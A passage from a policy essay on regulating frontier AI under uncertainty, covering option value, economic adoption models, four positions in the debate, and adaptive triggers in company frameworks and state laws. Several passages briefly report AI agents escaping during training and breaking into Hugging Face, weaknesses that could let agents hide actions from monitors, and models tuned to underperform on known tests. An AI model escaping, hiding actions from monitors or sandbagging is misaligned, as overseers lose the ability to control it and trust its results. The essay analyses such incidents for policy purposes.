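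0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

That is positive, so a simple calculation favours publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay costs one point of benefit, the developer can wait and publish only if the model is safe:

0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Waiting is worth 4.1 points more. Economists call this gain an option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open.

The answer changes if the developer can withdraw the model. A company that offers a model only through its own servers might stop an attack early and limit the damage to 5 points. Releasing the model now would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, slightly more than waiting. If the year of testing produced no new information, publishing the weights a year late would be worth only 3.1, less than publishing them today.

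The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. A licensing law can be hard to repeal once it has created an agency with staff and a budget, and large companies that have paid to comply may lobby to keep the law because it deters smaller rivals. If Congress expects to learn a lot within a year and thinks serious harm is unlikely in the meantime, it may do better to wait. It can also give the law an expiry date, whereas published weights can't be recalled. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument against releasing weights early than against a temporary duty to report incidents.

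Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to keep as many regulatory options open as they can. They think the case for this is overwhelming for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible. But keeping an option open takes work. A government with no evaluators or access to incident data in 2028 can't regulate well that year, even if it kept its legal freedom to do so.

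Delay also has less value if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, because harms are discovered sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if users can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside a real market.

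Gans's argument works well for a tutoring program that a school can drop after a bad term, but badly for irreversible harm, because the first evidence could be the catastrophe itself. A compromise is to learn from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide between full release and withdrawal. They find that a tax on expected harm can't achieve the best outcome, because developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs.

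### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) calculates how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might lead to a disaster. In the model, if the disaster happens, some industries can return to the old technology and others cannot. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic with every year without one.

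In simplified form, an industry should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The last term is the present value of all the later losses from being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. An industry that adopts at once thus faces about a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck in a disaster.

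By their formula, three years without a disaster would lower μ only from 20% to 17.7%. Because optimism grows this slowly, adoption should start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Their most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption when the damage in an industry would exceed what the technology produces there. A more capable technology then does more damage, and a short delay matters less when the eventual gains are enormous. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Solving their condition for these cases shows that the faster technology should start to spread earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, but take much longer to reach the most dangerous industries.

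Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on assumptions like those in this example, so it is not advice to ban AI from offices until the 2030s. In the example, the new technology is no better than the old one on the first day, so early adopters gain almost nothing. A disaster causes continuing damage of one to five times an industry's output, and society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. If damages are small, the surprising result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

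The policy lesson depends less on the exact numbers. Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. A uniform tax can slow them down, but it can't change which industries go first, and an industry that could do great public harm may face little private risk. A regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk industries adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait. For example, an accounting firm could use an autonomous agent years before a power grid operator does. The model is about where people use a technology, so it supports limits of this kind much more directly than limits on training new models.

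### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the most extreme trade-off, between economic growth and human extinction. In his simplest model, society should keep using advanced AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance that AI ends humanity, g is the yearly growth it brings, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and consumption to be about $40,000 per person, which makes v roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and δ is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should continue. If δ is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and no study could tell them apart.

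In his fuller model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction in return for permanent growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At γ = 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises.

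| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Two ministers who agree on every forecast could thus accept risks as different as 35% and 1.9% because they value extra wealth differently. The last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Its figures are so much higher because longer lives and extinction both affect how many years people live.

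Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

Jones leaves out the important option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would consider extinction much worse. The model is also of little use in judging a three-year testing law, because none of the economic evidence suggests permanent growth of 10% by 2029.

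Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. The result assumes that the money would reduce the risk. If nobody knows how to do that, the right budget could be far smaller.

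The same value of $10 million per life can be used to roughly assess the three-month delay discussed earlier. The delay might cost the American economy $75 billion, which is equivalent to 7,500 deaths. Considering only deaths, the testing law would be worth the delay if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 0.75 percentage points. A senator who puts that chance at 0.1% should reject the law on these grounds, because the chance can't fall by that much. If a senator puts it at 10%, the law would be worth the delay if it removed about a thirteenth of the danger.

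### Four positions in the debate

The first position got its slogan from Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project had published proposals for American regulation under a similar title in August. Amodei wants outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He argues that slowing down without a full pause would give safety work time to catch up while democracies kept their lead.

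Others want governments to base regulation on established evidence. Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues made a prominent case for evidence-based policy in *Science* in 2025. They wanted governments to help produce the evidence rather than wait until it is complete, through more transparency from developers, evaluations before release and monitoring of harms afterwards. Some others who call for evidence-based policy are more reluctant to support new duties. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, especially when the companies hold most of the evidence.

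The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to build resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. They would strengthen defences that limit damage from any source, such as cybersecurity, and encourage competition and open models. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, arguing that this would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society more fragile if a safeguard failed.

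The fourth group wants above all to avoid slowing innovation. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone who wants a restriction shows that serious harm is likely. Supporters consider unnecessary rules harmful in themselves, because nobody can count the products that a rule prevented. The administration has not always followed this view. It negotiated the voluntary accord on outside audits and suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

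### Where the four positions disagree

The entries in this table are a reading of each position, and individual supporters will differ.

| Position | Probabilities | Values | What government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace the frontier | Severe harm is fairly likely and could come within years | Safety is worth some lost speed, but not the lead over authoritarian states | Verify what companies do and help them slow down together |
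| Regulate on established evidence | Too uncertain to justify the strictest rules yet | Those who impose a cost should be able to justify it | Collect evidence well, but also entrench poor rules |
| Build resilience | Sudden catastrophe is unlikely, and effects spread slowly | Power should not be concentrated | Strengthen defences, but not keep the technology in a few hands |
| Avoid slowing innovation | Falling behind China is the more likely disaster | Growth, freedom to experiment and national power | Little in advance without doing more harm than good |

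A policymaker can find out which column matters most to someone by asking whether a change in that column would change the person's mind. Amodei's position depends heavily on probabilities, because most of his case for slowing down would disappear if he lowered his estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from one in four to one in a thousand. In the invented table, a one-in-four chance of acceleration favours staged duties over strict limits, which fits his preference for pacing over a pause.

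Narayanan and Kapoor would probably change their position less. Even if they accepted Amodei's figure, they could still argue that restrictions on who may build models would fail and leave society more exposed, because they disagree with him largely about what government can do. They also have a regret argument, since drastic restrictions could do lasting damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The slow adoption in the economic data supports their view of benefits and job losses. It supports their view of cyberattacks less, because criminals adopt new tools faster than hospitals do. It supports their view of accidents inside AI companies least, because those can happen before any customer has adopted the technology.

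People who want laws to rest on established evidence disagree with Amodei mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about whether a legislature would repeal a bad rule. More evidence would help the two sides agree on some measures, but they would still disagree about how much evidence a law needs.

People want to avoid slowing innovation for different reasons. One senator may oppose a testing law because he thinks severe harm is very unlikely, another because she thinks regulators would do the tests badly, and a third because he would accept considerable risk to stay ahead of China. New test results could persuade the first, and a successful pilot by a competent agency could persuade the second. Neither would do much to persuade the third, who might still support a test if it ran alongside development without delaying it.

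The four groups agree most on requirements that produce information. Amodei's outside evaluators, the monitoring proposed in the *Science* paper and the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want all depend on knowing what has gone wrong, and even the administration's accord includes an external auditor. The groups disagree much more about whether a government should be able to block a release, because that power is useful only if severe harm is likely enough and officials can recognise a dangerous model in time.

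## Policies that change when agreed evidence appears

Senators who disagree about whether a regulator should be able to block a model may still agree on what evidence would change their minds. One might come to support the power if an AI agent shut down a hospital, and another might stop supporting it if two years of tests found no problems. An adaptive policy sets such conditions in advance, so that a government can tighten or loosen its rules without debating the probabilities again.

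### What an adaptive policy contains

For years, London's flood planners have used a plan that can change with the evidence. They track the sea level and the state of the river walls, and they plan to choose a successor to the Thames Barrier around 2040, decades before they expect to need it. A policy for frontier AI can also track chosen measures and schedule decisions before they become urgent, on a much shorter timetable.

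A policy that changes when agreed evidence appears begins with a step that is useful in most futures. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide, developed with the Montreal AI institute Mila, that advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and preserve their capacity to adapt. Replacing a hospital's outdated software fits that advice. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls testing good "but clearly insufficient" and wants countries to strengthen their defences.

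The government then chooses indicators that it will measure regularly, such as METR's task horizon or the number of unauthorised actions per 10,000 agent runs. Legislators need to set the thresholds that trigger action before the measurements arrive, because afterwards each side will argue for whichever threshold suits it. They also need a prepared response, which means a drafted rule, a budget and evaluators under contract.

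Someone must have the authority and the duty to decide whether a model has reached a trigger. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, with oversight from a board committee. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this. An outsider can't easily tell who at OpenAI would have to act.

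The last element is a review date, when the government checks whether the indicators still measure anything useful. Within months of its introduction, METR's old task suite stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours, and a trigger tied to it could have failed unnoticed.

### Why triggers have to come early

Suppose Congress wants compulsory tests in force before AI agents can complete software projects that take a person a working year. If the rule takes 18 months to enact and the task horizon doubles every four months, the task horizon meanwhile grows by a factor of

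2^(18/4) ≈ 23

If the task horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold during the lead time. Congress therefore has to start when the horizon is only one twenty-third or one sixth of a working year, depending on how fast it grows. The table shows the latest starting point for different lead times, assuming a 50-week working year.

| Time needed to bring the rule into force | Latest start if the task horizon doubles every 4 months | Latest start if it doubles every 7 months |
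|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.2 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 6 months | 18 weeks | 28 weeks |
| 1 month | 42 weeks | 45 weeks |

The task horizon is already about one working week. On the faster trend, it will pass 2.2 weeks around May 2027, so if Congress needs 18 months to act, it has almost no time to wait for more evidence. On the slower trend, Congress could wait until autumn 2028.

Shortening the lead time makes this disagreement much less important. With a lead time of 18 months, the two starting points differ almost fourfold, but with one month they are nearly the same. If Congress passes a law now and leaves its strongest power dormant, a regulator can activate that power quickly without anyone having to settle the doubling time first. The time taken to measure also counts towards the lead time. The biology trial took about six months to publish, so a trigger based on a similar trial would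 have to come at least six months earlier.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants people to draft good laws before the next serious incident. He thinks that after such an incident the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater than today, but the typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI and the public might want the companies punished. If he is right, a bill written calmly in 2027 could prevent a late or excessive response.

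### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm occurs when a regulator acts against a model that would have done no serious harm. A missed alarm occurs when she lets a dangerous one through. If a false alarm costs F, a missed alarm costs M and acting would prevent the harm, she should act when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

Suppose that holding back a safe model for three months costs $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $50 billion. A policymaker should then hold back any model with more than a 3.8% chance of being dangerous.

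In practice, the policymaker sees a test score and must choose the score that triggers action. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. A low trigger catches 95% of the dangerous models but also stops 30% of the safe ones, while a high trigger catches only 60% of the dangerous models and stops 5% of the safe ones.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed per 100 | Safe models held per 100 | Total cost if a miss costs $50 billion | Total cost if a miss costs $20 billion |
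|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 28.5 | $69.5 billion | $62 billion |
| High | 2 | 4.75 | $109.5 billion | $49.5 billion |

The low trigger is better if a miss costs more than about $27 billion. But six in seven of its alarms would be false, so officials may start to ignore it. They can avoid this by using a cheaper response. If extra monitoring would prevent the same harm for $200 million per model, the low trigger is better whenever a miss costs more than $2.7 billion. A regulator can therefore require monitoring at a low score and hold back a release only at a high one.

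OpenAI has set a low threshold of this kind for pausing work in its own research. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

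OpenAI also tested its new monitors on records of the July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about that attack when it built the system, so a real escape in September is better evidence of how well the monitors work. They flagged that escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

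### Company thresholds and pauses

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks often contain "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds safeguards if a model reaches a given capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model meets it if, given suitable tools, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might meet this level. The company then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to work on the model. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. The threshold changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not stop its release.

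OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. But the company had not prepared this response in advance, and it was still defining many of its new security standards in the weeks after the attack.

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI's own agents found ways to escape during security tests. Staff fixed the flaws, and the company decided for itself that it was safe to resume training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.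 OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, because a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But it means the promise lapses in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

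InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports a different kind of delay, which Anthropic announced in November. The company moved the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). It also plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so 14 days would be too short for a serious outside examination, while the longer period would leave enough time.

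TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, the new date, or whether the safety work is finished. The post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but outsiders still cannot judge whether Anthropic will be ready in January.

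On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

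A small calculation shows one reason for the comparison problem. Suppose one company's software splits a text into 1,250 pieces, and its model has a perplexity of 8. A rival's model predicts the whole text equally well, but its software splits the text into 1,500 pieces. The rival would report

8^(1,250/1,500) ≈ 5.7

and appear to have the better model. A regulator could fix this by measuring per character on a secret text, but would still miss the gains from reasoning. Perplexity is therefore too weak to serve as a trigger on its own.

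### Legal thresholds and dates

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should be exempt. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it, without new legislation. That makes the EU's threshold easier to adapt than the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which only a joint resolution of Congress could change.

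The EU's dates have proved less dependable. On 27 July 2026, the EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software for hiring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of these duties had been due to apply six days later. The duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

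New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California, whose law has been in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the 72 hours start when the company establishes that an incident occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. A company that searches its records slowly therefore reports later. In the Hugging Face attack, just over 30 hours passed between the escape and the break-in, so even a prompt report could have arrived too late to stop the break-in. Such reports mainly help in deciding what to do next.

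Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, with similar requirements and independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those audits will provide early evidence of whether auditors can do the work that some in Congress want to require nationwide.

| Threshold or rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Acted on, with stricter controls and then a release |
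| OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop training | Acted on in summer and September, and training has resumed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Removed in February |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced, with no public result yet |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | In force since August 2025 |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open, main duties untested |
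| Illinois's SB 315 | Untested |

### Triggers for loosening rules

Agencies rarely give up powers voluntarily, so a law should also specify what evidence would reduce its burden. OpenAI's proposal includes this idea, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposed limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

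A run of clean tests is an obvious trigger for loosening rules, but a short run proves little. If evaluators test 20 models and find no serious fault, the share of faulty models could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 clean tests, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The tests might also be missing faults. To check, a regulator could give evaluators some models in which researchers have planted a fault. If the evaluators catch 18 out of 20 planted faults and find no serious faults in the companies' own models, the regulator has a fair case for shorter tests on minor updates.

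Other triggers can speed up useful applications. If a controlled trial shows that an AI system prevents deaths or serious medical errors, evaluators could review it first, and hospitals could receive money to adopt it. A company's own list of successful cases should not be enough to trigger either step.

### A plan for the testing law, 2027 to 2029

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bills the old one hasn't passed will lapse. Wiblin reports that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He thinks compulsory incident reporting might attract that much support. Congress could also fund government evaluators through a bill the president would find hard to refuse, such as the yearly defence bill.

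The following plan starts with those measures.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | Congress reintroduces the testing bill and funds evaluators, who begin voluntary tests alongside development |
| By December 2027 | Congress passes incident reporting, compulsory tests and a dormant power to block a release |
| July 2028 | Compulsory tests begin, both before internal use and before release |
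| January 2029 | A new president takes office, and the regulator publishes her first full review |
| July 2029 | The regulator shortens, keeps or extends the tests for each class of model |
| December 2029 | The law expires unless Congress renews it, after a separate report on effects expected later |

The year of voluntary tests should let compulsory ones start about six months after the law passes instead of 18. If the president vetoes the law, Congress can still fund evaluators and hold hearings, and officials can use the reports and audits from New York and Illinois.

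The triggers below are illustrative starting points, which Congress should adjust once it has a year of data.

| Indicator | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: task horizon at 50% success | 18 working weeks, or no evaluator can measure it | Any tests not yet compulsory become so, and new models wait 60 days before helping to build their successors |
| Capability: attacks on a test network with human defenders | Success in three of ten attempts | Only approved defenders get the model for 90 days, while hospitals and utilities repair flaws |
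| Incidents: unauthorised actions by a company's agents | One that seriously harms outsiders, or more than one in 10,000 test runs | The company stops similar runs until an outside evaluator has checked the repairs |
| Adoption: agents in critical services | 10% of operators let agents act without human approval | Operators must be able to run the service without AI |
| Adoption: AI in firms' core business | Below 22% at the end of 2028 | The government spends more on training and replacing old systems |
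| Benefits: controlled trials | A clear reduction in deaths or serious errors | Evaluators finish their tests within 30 days, and public services receive money to adopt the system |

The 18-week figure is the earlier table's value for a six-month lead time and a task horizon that doubles every four months. On that trend, the trigger would be met in about May 2028, bringing the compulsory tests forward by two months. If the task horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger would be met a year later, and companies would face only the routine tests until then. The 22% figure is roughly what firms' adoption rate would be at the end of 2028 under the slowest of the earlier projections.

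The law should give the head of the testing agency 14 days to decide whether a model has reached a capability or incident trigger. The health department could decide whether a trigger for medical benefits has been reached. If the responsible official makes no decision by the deadline, the prepared response should take effect automatically. The official could still reject the response, but would have to publish the reasons.

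### When companies evade or ignore triggers

A developer may avoid setting off a trigger by stopping training just below a computing threshold or by tuning a model to do badly on a known test. New York closes one loophole by counting computation used after the initial training. Regulators can also keep some tests secret and use indicators that the developer doesn't control, such as reports from victims. These measures don't fully solve the problem of models recognising a test, so evaluators also need records from ordinary use.

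Incident triggers can give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a company expects a report to cause a delay that costs $100 million. If it hides the incident, it has a 50% chance of getting caught and facing the same delay plus a fine. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $100 million. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, but better detection has a limited effect when the fine is this small. To deter concealment, Congress would need much larger fines, or protection and rewards for employees who report it.

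Bad measurement is harder to avoid, since each indicator covers only part of the chain from capability to harm. The plan therefore includes several indicators and requires more caution when a model can't be measured. This will cause some false alarms, which are acceptable if the result is a 60-day wait, but a permanent ban would need much stronger evidence.

Competition is the most serious objection to these policies, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge supports it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. OpenAI complains that its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races in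 order to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race.

A law that applies the same trigger to every American developer removes much of this pressure, though not the pressure from abroad. The same fear of losing could lead a president to suspend the law just when a model reaches the trigger. Congress could require the president to report any suspension to it within days, and could limit the suspension to 90 days unless both houses vote to extend it. The president could still ignore the evidence for three months, and at the faster rate the task horizon would grow by about two thirds in that time.
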